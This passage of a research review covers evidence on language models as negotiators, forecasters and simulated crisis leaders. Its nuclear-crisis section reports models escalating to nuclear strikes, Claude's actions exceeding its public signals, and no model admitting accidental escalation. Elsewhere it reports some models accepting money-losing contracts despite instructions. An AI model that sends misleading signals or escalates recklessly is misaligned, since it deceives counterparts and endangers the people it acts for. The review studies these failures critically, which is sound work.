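Evidence on newer models is patchy. *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with an agent that builds up a store of reusable skills. In the Diplomacy game the paper describes, GPT-5.4 spread its units over three fronts, stayed at five supply centres for 13 consecutive phases, and chose the same plan, securing its Balkan frontier, in 14 of 15 steps. The other agent repeated one simple pattern of naval cooperation and reached six centres. The difference is too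 small, and one game too few, to rank the two, but GPT-5.4's failure to change a plan that wasn't working resembles what Yao and colleagues saw in models a year older.

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines messages from models trained by trial and error to play Diplomacy. Some are shrewd, such as one that offers a demilitarised zone only if a particular fleet withdraws first, so the recipient has to act before it gets anything. Others promise far too much. In one, France guarantees never to move any unit into Burgundy, which borders Paris. An experienced player would give that guarantee little weight, however fluent the wording.

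*Age of LLM* (2026) reports the most recent figures on whether models reach agreements, using a different game. Two models fight for control of a map, cannot see everything the other does, and may propose peace at any time. The models accepted one of 14 peace proposals, three of 46 ceasefires and three of 59 ultimatums. Gemini Flash 3.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro issued the accepted ultimatums.

The scoring explains most of this apparent failure of diplomacy. Peace gives each side one point, and a victory gives the winner three. If the loser gets nothing, two evenly matched players can each expect 1.5 points from fighting on, which is more than peace offers. Fighting carries no penalty here, so avoiding it creates no surplus to divide, and there is usually no deal that both sides would prefer to fighting. The models were probably right to refuse peace. To find out whether AI agents can avoid needless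 conflict, researchers need games in which conflict is wasteful, and they need to know what each side would have accepted.

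## How well language models bargain over a deal

Bargaining over a sale is a cleaner test of negotiation than a war game in which peace scores too little to be worth accepting. When a deal is possible, a buyer and seller who fail to agree both lose out. The experimenters set both reservation values, so they know when a deal was possible. They can also measure separately whether the parties reach a deal, how much surplus it creates, and who gets it.

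When only the price is in dispute, the surplus depends only on whether the parties agree. In the earlier example of the machine, deals at 81 and 99 both create a surplus of 20, which is lost only if the parties fail to agree. When they also negotiate quantity, delivery or a guarantee, they can reach a deal and still lose surplus if other terms would have suited both better.

### The limit that theory sets

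Some of these losses are unavoidable, even between flawless negotiators. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem shows this for a buyer and a seller whose values are private, when neither can be sure that a worthwhile deal exists. In that case, no trading procedure can meet four conditions at once: the parties trade whenever the buyer values the good more than the seller does, neither gains by misstating its value, neither expects to lose by taking part, and no outsider adds money. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) uses the theorem as background to its experiments.

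In the standard example, the buyer's value v and the seller's value c are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. With ideal trading, the good changes hands half the time. The surplus averages 1/6 over all pairs, counting pairs that shouldn't trade as zero.

However, a buyer can always imitate one whose value is slightly lower, so honesty is worthwhile only if the procedure lets the buyer gain as much as the one it could imitate, plus the small difference in value whenever that other buyer would trade. Under ideal trading, a buyer with value t trades with probability t, the chance that the seller's value is lower. Adding up these amounts from 0 to v shows that a buyer with value v must gain at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. By the same argument, the seller also needs an average gain of 1/6. Together they need 1/3, but trading creates an average gain of only 1/6.

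The best feasible procedure gives up the least valuable trades. The parties trade only when v exceeds c by at least 1/4. A gap of size g = v − c has probability density 1 − g (large gaps are rarer), so the average surplus is

∫ g(1 − g) dg, from g = 1/4 to g = 1, which equals 9/64.

Starting the same integral at 0 gives the ideal surplus, 1/6. The best procedure therefore achieves 27/32 of the ideal, or about 84%. It completes only 56% of the worthwhile trades, but the ones it misses would have produced little surplus. Judging a negotiation by its deal rate can therefore lead to a quite different conclusion from judging it by its surplus.

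A sealed-bid sale can reach this limit. Both sides write down a price, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the midpoint between the two. In one equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, a buyer who values the item at v bids 2v/3 + 1/12, and a seller whose cost is c asks 2c/3 + 1/4. With v = 0.8 and c = 0.6, the buyer bids about 0.62 and the seller asks 0.65, so they don't trade, even though the deal would be worth 0.2.

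An advisor could save that deal by telling the buyer to bid its full value of 0.8, but a buyer who always bid its full value would overpay whenever a lower bid would have secured the sale. A good advisor therefore recommends the lower bid to a buyer or the higher ask to a seller. As long as the two values stay private, better advice to one or both sides does not remove the 16% loss.

The theorem assumes that each side pursues its own interest without mistakes. Two negotiators who are more candid or accommodating than their interests require could together do better than 84%. High deal rates between language models are therefore consistent with the theorem, and may partly mean that the models give away more than they should.

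### Whether the models reach a deal

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, compared models with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a theoretical benchmark in which each side makes its best move given its beliefs and updates those beliefs sensibly after every offer. In the experiment, a supplier makes goods for 30 each and sells them to a shop, which resells them for 60 each. Only the shop knows whether to expect demand of about 80 units or about 40. The two have up to ten rounds of messages and offers to agree on a quantity and a total payment. A profitable contract always exists, so the Myerson–Satterthwaite loss does not arise.

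In the main block of 2,160 negotiations, each of nine models played both sides against a copy of itself:

| Negotiators | Reached agreement | Average rounds | Share of possible surplus | Contracts that lost money for one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max) | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier models (GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-32B) | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 0.6% |
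| Baseline models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-14B) | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 19.2% |
| Bayesian benchmark | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 0% |

The overall agreement rate was 98.9%, but any pair that accepted almost everything would also score close to 100%. In almost a fifth of the baseline models' negotiations, one side accepted a contract with a negative expected profit, despite instructions to refuse. GPT-4o-mini did so in 36% of cases and Qwen2.5-14B in 20%. These were the only two models that did not reason step by step before answering. In 109 of the 138 unprofitable contracts, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from the goods.

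Testing whether a model can walk away requires cases where no deal is possible. Bergemann and colleagues included such cases in a tournament of 15,000 negotiations among five models from 2025: o3, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 products. No deal was possible for 200 of these products because the seller's minimum price was higher than the buyer's maximum. The models made binding offers through software commands and wrote their messages separately, so it was always clear which prices were real offers.

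When a deal was possible, the models reached one 86% to 98% of the time, depending on the model and its role. When no deal was possible, buyers almost never accepted a loss, and sellers did so in at most 2.3% of cases on average. Some sellers did worse against a strong opponent. With o3 as the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of these cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%. Both models had clear instructions about their limits and usually followed them, but they sometimes gave way under sustained pressure.

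Instructions can also make agreement less likely. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes an MIT-led competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. Every agent ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so the differences between them came from the prompts. They held about 120,000 negotiations over a chair sale, a lease and a job offer, and a later version of the paper cited by Liang and Xu covers 182,812. The agent with the best combined results reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations, one of the highest rates in the competition. GPT-4o-mini belongs to the baseline tier that agreed 97% of the time in the supply experiment, so a model's deal rate depends heavily on the task and the prompt.

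Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 score each prompt for warmth, meaning friendliness and sympathy for the other side's needs, and for dominance, meaning assertive and competitive behaviour. Each trait had a different effect on the three outcomes:

| Trait of the prompt | Deal rate | Surplus created | Value claimed once there is a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Higher | Higher over all negotiations with several issues, with no significant effect among completed deals | Lower |
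| Dominance | No significant effect | Lower among completed deals | Higher |

Warm agents created more surplus mainly by reaching agreement more often. In negotiations over several issues, the extra deals more than made up for their smaller share of each. However, warmth was not randomly assigned, and people who wrote friendly prompts may also have written better ones in other ways. Each pair of agents also met only once in each scenario, so the results don't show how a reputation for warmth or toughness would affect negotiations over time.

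### How much surplus the deals create

The models in Liang and Xu's main experiment realised 95.4% of the possible surplus. Of the missing 4.6 points, 2.9 came from agreements that looked sound but had poor terms, 1.1 from failures to agree, and 0.6 from contracts that lost money for one side. Gemini 3 Pro realised 99.8% of the surplus, whereas GPT-4o-mini realised 84.6%.

Delay reduced these gains further. Both agents knew the discount factors that made later agreements worth less. With a factor of 0.9, for example, a profit of 100 is worth 90 after one more round and 81 after two. After discounting, the models kept 66% of the surplus, compared with 96% for the benchmark. Qwen3-Max realised 98.7% before discounting but only 50.8% after, because it took 3.75 rounds on average. A round between two models lasts seconds, so the loss comes mostly from the experiment's rules. It would be real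 in talks where negotiators need approval from their capital for every new offer.

The extra rounds partly reflect how the models handled private information. A seller making the first offer should propose terms that only a buyer with high demand would accept, and so learn which kind of buyer it faces. Instead, sellers opened with an average of 60.5 units, about midway between the two levels of demand. Buyers with high demand sometimes pretended demand was low to get better terms, as theory predicts. But they did so least when they were impatient, which is when the benchmark gives them the strongest reason to.

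Negotiations with many terms are a harder test, because the parties can gain by trading concessions on what each cares about least. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) has a buyer and a seller negotiate ten terms for a car, including price, delivery time, colour and warranty. Each side privately gives the terms different weights. In some runs, the researchers also gave one or both sides a ranked list of the other's priorities. They ran each arrangement 100 times with the open model Qwen3-235B and replicated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1.

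Qwen3-235B did not reliably benefit from knowing the other side's priorities. A skilled seller who learns that the buyer badly wants fast delivery would offer it in return for a higher price, but Qwen3-235B tended to offer it and ask for little in return. When only the seller knew the other side's priorities, the buyer's result improved and the seller's got worse. When both sides knew each other's priorities, their combined score rose slightly, from 1.096 to 1.148, on a scale where each side scores 0 at its walk-away point and 1 for its ideal contract.

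The models often identified the other side's priorities correctly and early in their written reasoning, so poor understanding does not explain their inefficient contracts. Cosentino and colleagues examined each turn and found that the models often made concessions without gaining on their own priorities. When the researchers required the models to name something to give and something to ask for before each offer, individual offers looked more strategic, but the final contracts were no more efficient. Newer models may do better, but skill at inferring an opponent's aims does not show that a model can recommend good offers.

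### Who gets the surplus

Deal rates no longer distinguish the best models from each other, according to *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Their benchmark, TERMS-Bench, put 13 models through 1,800 price negotiations each against a program with a hidden reservation value, degree of urgency and bargaining stance. Because the researchers fully controlled this opponent, they could attribute differences in results to the models.

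TERMS-Bench scores an agent by multiplying its agreement rate by the average share of the surplus it gets when it agrees. An agent that closes 98% of feasible deals and takes 40% of the surplus scores 0.39, and one that closes 90% and takes 55% scores 0.50. The second agent gets more for its owner even though it misses more feasible deals. Zhang and colleagues found that frontier models had nearly identical deal rates but differed in how much surplus they took, how well they judged the opponent and how reliably they followed the rules. The benchmark also includes runs in which the model receives the exact probabilities of the opponent's hidden traits, or the traits themselves. These runs can distinguish a model that misjudges its opponent from one that judges correctly but bargains badly.

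#### Opening offers

Anchoring is the tendency of a first figure to pull later judgements towards it. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, the model with the most extreme opening price also got the best results:

| Model | Deals closed as buyer | Share of surplus as buyer | Deals closed as seller | Share of surplus as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98% | 47% | 96% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 45% | 92% | 73% |
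| GPT-4.1 | 94% | 34% | 95% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94% | 35% | 92% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 24% | 95% | 58% |

As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its reservation value (the lowest price it would accept), while the other models opened at about twice theirs. Each round, it then gave up an average of 55% of the remaining gap between its offer and that minimum. With a minimum of $100, it would open at about $304, then drop to $192 and then $141. The high opening left room to find out what the buyer would pay, and the large concessions kept the talks going. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer but still closed the fewest deals.

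A comparison of only five models can't prove that o3 succeeded because of its opening offer, since o3 also reasoned at greater length than some of its rivals. The standard prompt for every model included advice to open aggressively, and the rules required the seller to name the first price, which helps explain why sellers usually got more. But Cosentino and colleagues found a similar pattern in their car negotiations, where the final agreement was much more closely related to the first price proposed than to the weights the two sides gave to the terms. An opponent may therefore be able to shift a model's position considerably just by naming the first price.

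Bergemann and colleagues also tried to train small Qwen3 models to bargain. Imitating examples from DeepSeek-R1 roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but led to fewer deals. Further training by trial and error against GPT-4.1 restored the deal rate but lost some of the extra share. The researchers blame the reward, which scored walking away from a bad offer the same as accepting it. The same could happen with any agent trained to close deals.

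#### The choice of model

The split also depends on which models meet. Liang and Xu paired three flagship models with each other in both roles. Combining those results with the games each played against itself gives the buyer's share of the surplus:

| Seller | GPT-5.2 as buyer | Gemini 3 Pro as buyer | Qwen3-Max as buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 54% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43% | 54% | 61% |
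| Qwen3-Max | 66% | 79% | 91% |

When models bought from the same seller, Qwen3-Max always did best, but it was also the weakest seller. Liang and Xu describe Gemini 3 Pro as the strongest model in these mixed pairings because it averaged 67% as a buyer, but half of its opponents were Qwen3-Max sellers, which gave up far more than the others. A single ranking of bargaining skill would therefore mislead anyone choosing a model for only one role.

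The number in the prompt that set each side's patience could matter more than the choice of model. When the buyer was patient and the seller impatient, the buyer's share of the surplus was 91% in the benchmark and 71% between models. With the patience reversed, it was 13% in the benchmark and 40% between models. The models responded in the right direction but stayed closer to an even split. Liang and Xu attribute 90% of the explained variation in the split to patience, though all four factors in their analysis together explain only 15% of the total variation.

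#### Language models against purpose-built programs

Conventional programs can also automate bargaining. In November 2026, de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues published *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, a tournament in a simulated freight market. Shippers and carriers negotiated prices with several partners at once, and a matching procedure then decided which of the agreed deals went ahead. Nine language models lost 32 of 36 comparisons with the two strongest conventional programs and won none. One of those programs calculated the expected value of possible offers, and the other had learned to imitate a stronger negotiator.

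The language models were small, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and ran on one workstation. DeepSeek-R1 with 70 billion parameters was matched in only 2.5% of negotiations because it kept exceeding a 90-second time limit. The best of the nine, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, earned the highest raw profit of any shipper, though the difference was not statistically significant. The results therefore don't show that a frontier model would lose, but they suggest that a ministry with a well-defined negotiation over price should also test a conventional program, which costs little to run.

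The tournament also showed that a program that bargains well in isolated negotiations can fail when the other side has alternatives. A conventional program that had learned by trial and error in such negotiations beat all eight rival carriers when carriers were scarce. When shippers were scarce and carriers had to compete for them, its match rate fell from 62% to 16%.

### Agents that bargain for real people

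In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude models buy and sell their belongings. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to trade, at what prices and in what style. Each person received a $100 budget, and the agents negotiated without human approval. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the participants then exchanged the goods.

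The company also ran three parallel markets that did not lead to real exchanges. Participants did not know which market was real until they had completed a survey. In two of the parallel markets, the company randomly assigned each person's agent to run on either Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. The median price was $12, and for the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Opus sold one broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

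People hardly noticed the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus at 4.05 and deals by Haiku at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 those with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. People can apparently lose money through a weaker agent and remain satisfied, so their satisfaction is a poor measure of how well the agent bargained.

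*Project Deal* measured prices much better than surplus, because nobody knew what each item was worth to each person. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. The purchase counts as a completed deal at an agreed price, but it probably created little value for him.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, measured this weakness. Employees in six offices each offered a book, and agents traded the books after a five-minute chat with each owner. The owners also ranked ten books themselves. Given two of these books, an agent picked the one its owner preferred 61% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about what their owners wanted. Experiments with assigned reservation values leave out this problem, since the agents don't have to learn their clients'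 preferences.

In both of its projects, Anthropic found that the model mattered more than the instructions, and telling an agent in *Project Deal* to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on sales or prices. Prompts made a large difference in the MIT competition, but contestants there had days to refine strategies for a fixed model, while *Project Deal* participants mostly made a remark about style in a short interview. Aggressive sellers in *Project Deal* did get about $6 more per item, almost entirely because they had named higher asking prices. Together with the results on patience, this suggests that numbers in an agent's instructions affect a deal more than a request to be tough.

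### What carries over to diplomacy

The weaknesses models showed in these experiments could easily appear in diplomatic work, since none of them depends on the subject being cars or freight. A model that drafts offers for a trade delegation may give too much weight to the other side's opening figure, recommend a concession without asking for anything in return, or cross a limit after long pressure. Officials can guard against some of these errors by setting their own limits and opening position before they consult the model, and by checking what each proposed concession would bring in return.

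The high rates of agreement are much less likely to carry over. In most of the simulated negotiations, the software treats an accepted offer as final, so an agent never has to consider whether the other side will comply, as governments often must. In the earlier example of preventive war, an equal split fails because the rising state cannot commit to respecting it next year. An agent could realise 99% of the surplus in a supply contract and still be unable to solve this problem.

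The experiments also give each agent a defined goal, usually a reservation value or a profit formula. Liang and Xu recommend that firms automatically check the profit on every contract a weaker model accepts, which would catch nearly all the bad contracts they found. No similar check exists for a treaty that exchanges sanctions relief for inspections, because officials have no agreed rate for converting one into the other. If an agent is only somewhat better than chance at predicting which book its owner would prefer after a short interview, a ministry can't assume that a page of instructions conveys its priorities in a peace negotiation.

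A simulated agent has one client, whereas a government's negotiator answers to several. The defence ministry may care most about where troops withdraw to, and the finance ministry about who pays for reconstruction. The ministries also negotiate with each other, and the worst deal they would accept can change during the talks. An agent that makes a concession on troops in exchange for money may please the finance ministry but lose the defence ministry's support.

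Finally, nobody in these experiments has to win approval for a deal at home. Suppose that in the earlier dispute, where both governments prefer any share for A between 0.4 and 0.6 to war, B's parliament will reject any treaty that gives A more than 0.5. An AI agent that got A a share of 0.59 would score very well in most of these experiments, but B's parliament would reject the treaty, so A would have been better served by an agent that settled for 0.48.

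## How well models predict and understand an adversary in a crisis

In the bargaining model of war, two governments can fail to find a peaceful deal they both accept when they hold very different views of how a fight between them would go. An advisor that accurately predicted the other side's behaviour could therefore prevent some conflicts. By late 2026, AI systems were forecasting world events about as well as the best human forecasters. In a simulated nuclear crisis, however, slightly older models usually predicted their opponents fairly well but badly misjudged several of the moves that decided games.

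### Forecasting world events

The forecasting website Metaculus regularly compares bots, programs that forecast using language models, with ten professional human forecasters. Both groups assign probabilities to the same future events, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus combines the ten best bots' forecasts into one team forecast and does the same for the professionals. In summer 2026, the professionals beat the bots by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). Two equally good teams would usually differ by more than that through luck alone (p = 0.935).

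| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The scale is logarithmic. On a yes-or-no question, a deficit of 20 points means the bots gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did, for instance 57% instead of 70%. A deficit of 0.26 points would mean 69.8% instead of 70%.

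Four individual professionals still finished above every bot in the summer. Adding more bots to the team didn't help, since all 274 together scored −12.1. A ministry that wanted AI forecasts would do better to combine those of a few strong systems than those of as many systems as possible.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, recalls writing a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. By August 2026, de Neufville had changed that view. A bot was then leading the summer Cup, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that AI systems finished first and second in September, the first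 time an AI had won the Cup.

Much of this success comes from the software built around the models. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists one of Metaculus's own, fairly simple bots in 33rd place in the spring 2026 Cup, when a bot from de Neufville's company came third. The stronger systems typically run several searches for news and combine forecasts from several models.

A second benchmark, ForecastBench, gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it estimated how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the result. Good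 Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objection is reasonable. An AI system that relies on prediction-market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, even when the market is overreacting to the news. *The copier line* finds that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench demonstrably beat the market price they saw. A government trying to guess a rival's secret plans may have no well-informed market to consult.

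#### How much of this concerns geopolitics

Metaculus includes geopolitical questions in its tournaments, but its spring 2026 report doesn't score them separately. A separate score would mean little anyway, because professional forecasters answered only 99 of the scored questions. Those questions came from 17 categories, which is about six per category if they were spread evenly. The examples Metaculus gives are about companies: how many cars Tesla would deliver and whether OpenAI would file to go public. ForecastBench generates some questions from a database of armed conflict, but forecasters can answer many of its automatically generated questions well by looking up how often similar events have happened.

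Tests on past crises can also overstate models' ability, because the outcomes may be in their training data. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) reports earlier findings that instructing a model to ignore the outcome is not a reliable solution. Its own experiment uses a conflict that began after the models were trained and gives them only the information available at each moment. Live tournaments also avoid the problem, because the events haven't happened yet. The paper also cites a 2025 study, *EvolveCast*, which found that models usually revise their forecasts too little when new evidence arrives, a weakness that matters more in a crisis than in routine forecasting.

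### A simulated nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how models predict an adversary. In its simulation, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. The two countries loosely resemble the Cold War superpowers. One has better technology and more nuclear warheads, and the other has a larger army and a leader who takes more risks.

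Every turn had three steps. In the reflection step, a model assessed the situation, its opponent's credibility, and its own skill at forecasting. In the forecast step, it predicted the opponent's next action and stated its confidence. In the decision step, it chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which could differ from the signal. It also had to explain how its action fitted its forecast.

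Both sides chose at the same time, so neither saw the other's signal until the turn ended. Each model could see its opponent's last five signals and actions side by side. Major breaches, in which a country did far more than it had announced, stayed visible for longer.

The models chose from 30 actions described in words. Payne gave each action a score that the models did not see. These are some of them:

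| Score | Action |
|---|---|
| −95 | Complete surrender |
| −5 | Minimal concession, such as a symbolic gesture of restraint |
| 0 | Return to the positions held before the crisis |
| 40 | Military exercises and deployments |
| 80 | Full-scale conventional assault |
| 125 | Announcement that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| 450 | Tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
| 850 | Nuclear threat against major cities |
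| 1000 | All-out nuclear war |

The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two sides' actions was larger. A lead of five points on the territorial scale won the game outright. Nine games could run for up to 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the side with more territory at the deadline won.

#### Forecast errors

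Payne compared each forecast with what the opponent did:

| Model | Average error | Average tendency | Within 50 points | At least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 points | 6 points too high | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 points | 43 points too low | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 points | 55 points too high | 51% | 8% |

Only GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents overall. Gemini tended to expect more aggression than it met, an error that can contribute to what Jervis called a spiral. But when any of the models underestimated an opponent, the error was usually large, averaging 135 points for GPT-5.2, 172 for Claude and 179 for Gemini.

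The scale is so uneven that these averages are hard to interpret. A model that predicts a diplomatic protest (3) when the opponent launches a full-scale assault is off by 77 points, which is less than Claude's average error. Near the top of the scale, a model that predicts a threat against cities when the opponent issues a "final warning" (950) is off by 100 points, although the two actions are next to each other on the scale. The share of forecasts within 50 points has the same problem, since it counts a prediction of exercises as accurate when the opponent invades.

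The comparison between models is also rough. Gemini had a deadline in ten of its 14 games and Claude in six, so the two faced different forecasting tasks. Payne also does not compare the models with a simple rule, such as predicting that the opponent will repeat its last move, so it is unclear how much the models' lengthy analysis improved their predictions.

GPT-5.2's optimism about its opponents did not come from a general inability to forecast. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared 65 simple bots that all used the same prompt, and one running GPT-5.2 came third. Metaculus gave its bots news and asked them to forecast as neutral observers, whereas Payne had the model lead a country against a rival. A model's tournament record may therefore be a poor guide to how well it will judge an opponent when it is one of the players.

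#### Games with a deadline

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, but won six out of eight when there was one. Its highest action in a typical game rose from 175, moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, to 900. Claude went from six wins in six games to two in six. The opponents that had learned to expect restraint from GPT-5.2 were sometimes spectacularly wrong:

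| Scenario and turn | Predicted action | What GPT-5.2 chose | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource race, turn 15 of 15 | Claude: full-scale conventional assault | Tactical nuclear strike | 370 |
| Standoff, turn 11 of 12 | Claude: nuclear test as a demonstration | Nuclear threat against cities | 600 |
| Regime survival, turn 19 of 20 | Gemini: all-out conventional war | Several tactical nuclear strikes | 625 |
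| First strike, turn 5 of 15 | Gemini: nuclear threat against military forces | Final warning before a strategic strike | 600 |

Payne picked these cases as illustrations. They show that the models could fail badly, but Payne gives no separate error figure for games with a deadline, so it's unclear how much worse the forecasts were overall in those games.

In the standoff, Claude was close to winning and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier threat as a sign of weakening resolve. Claude noted that desperation might override whatever was holding GPT-5.2 back, but still predicted only a demonstration. In the first-strike game, Gemini noted that repeated empty threats might conceal preparations for a real attack, but forecast another threat. Both models gave too little weight to the danger they had identified.

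The rules alone gave Claude and Gemini good reason to expect GPT-5.2 to escalate. A player who is behind on the final turn will lose by doing nothing, and the game ends before anyone can retaliate. CICERO, the Diplomacy program, weighed how people usually behave against what they would gain by behaving differently. In these games, by contrast, Claude and Gemini seem to have relied mainly on GPT-5.2's record and neglected its incentives.

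But a deadline can't explain all four cases. The first-strike game ended ten turns early, and its prompt warned both players that whichever side struck first would probably survive. Payne acknowledges that each deadline came with a particular scenario, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

It is also doubtful that GPT-5.2 set out to deceive anyone. Payne argues that in the regime-survival game it exploited its reputation for restraint. But on the decisive turn it announced several nuclear strikes and chose exactly that action. Its opponent, Gemini, had to make its forecast before seeing the announcement, so a sudden change from GPT-5.2's earlier behaviour was enough to surprise it, even without a plan to deceive.

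Claude provides a clearer case of misleading signals. Its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of escalation. At the middle levels, between 200 and 500 points, its actions exceeded its announcements 70% of the time. The other models' displays showed this pattern, but Payne found that the models did not adapt to it.

#### Projection and accidents

Payne also found signs of projection, the tendency to assume that others reason like oneself. When Claude repeatedly went further than it had announced, GPT-5.2 concluded that Claude was bad at controlling its escalation. Payne thinks that Claude did this deliberately and that GPT-5.2, which valued consistency, did not consider that possibility.

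The evidence for projection is a few quotations. Claude's written reasoning suggests a deliberate strategy, but a model's stated reasons don't always reflect why it acted, so GPT-5.2 may have been partly right. If projection were the main cause of the errors, each model's forecasts should lean towards its own habits. GPT-5.2 fits this pattern in games without a deadline, where it was restrained and expected restraint. Claude fits it less well, since it was the most consistently aggressive model but its forecasts showed almost no bias in either direction.

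Accidents also caused misperception. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the software had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action up to three steps higher. Only the model that made the move was told of the change. Accidents occurred on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. The prompt suggested that models consider telling their opponent when an escalation was unintended, but none ever did. In the examples Payne gives, opponents treated the accidents as deliberate.

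An advisor could recommend admitting to an accident, but a deliberate attacker could make the same excuse. The admission would be more convincing if the country also did something a deliberate attacker would avoid, such as pulling the forces involved back from the border.

### Did the models escalate, or did the game make them?

The extent of the models' escalation attracted more attention than any other result. Payne counts tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games (95%). That may be somewhat too high, because the count includes every action scored at 450 or more, and two of those actions are threats. No model chose any of the eight conciliatory actions, which range from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. Their mildest action was to return to the positions held before the crisis, which made up 6.9% of all actions.

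The scoring explains part of this. One side's territorial gain is the other's loss, and neither earns anything for avoiding war. In Fearon's model, a deal lets both sides avoid the losses from fighting, which creates a surplus they can share. Here, fighting weakens a country's forces for later turns but doesn't reduce the value of winning, so peace creates no such surplus. The prompts also discouraged restraint. One told a leader that backing down would cause allies to defect, and another that failing to strike first meant certain destruction.

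Still, the scoring can't fully explain why no model tried a symbolic gesture in 329 turns. Such a gesture scores only five points less than returning to the starting positions, so a player would have given up very little territory by making one. It might have done so simply to see how its opponent responded.

The accident rule also caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars, while Gemini chose the third. In both accidents, GPT-5.2 chose a lower action and the software raised it to the maximum, in one case by three steps. The game then ended immediately, so GPT-5.2 had no chance to explain. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticises Payne for nevertheless writing that GPT-5.2 "proved willing" to go to all-out nuclear war.

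#### Replies to Payne

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between models show how models behave but reveal very little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They suggest that models escalate because of the texts they learn from. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Officials express their doubts in private, so models can't learn from them. If they are right, the same bias could affect forecasts, because a model that takes public threats at face value may expect too much aggression from a real adversary. Gemini's errors fit this explanation, but GPT-5.2's do not.

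A small experiment suggests that the design of the game matters more. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, had AI players lead two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. They avoided war again when the researchers gave one side tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when the researchers instructed that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

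League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their experiment also differed from Payne's in at least two ways, since it assigned no goals and allowed freely written moves, and they don't know which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model to find out.

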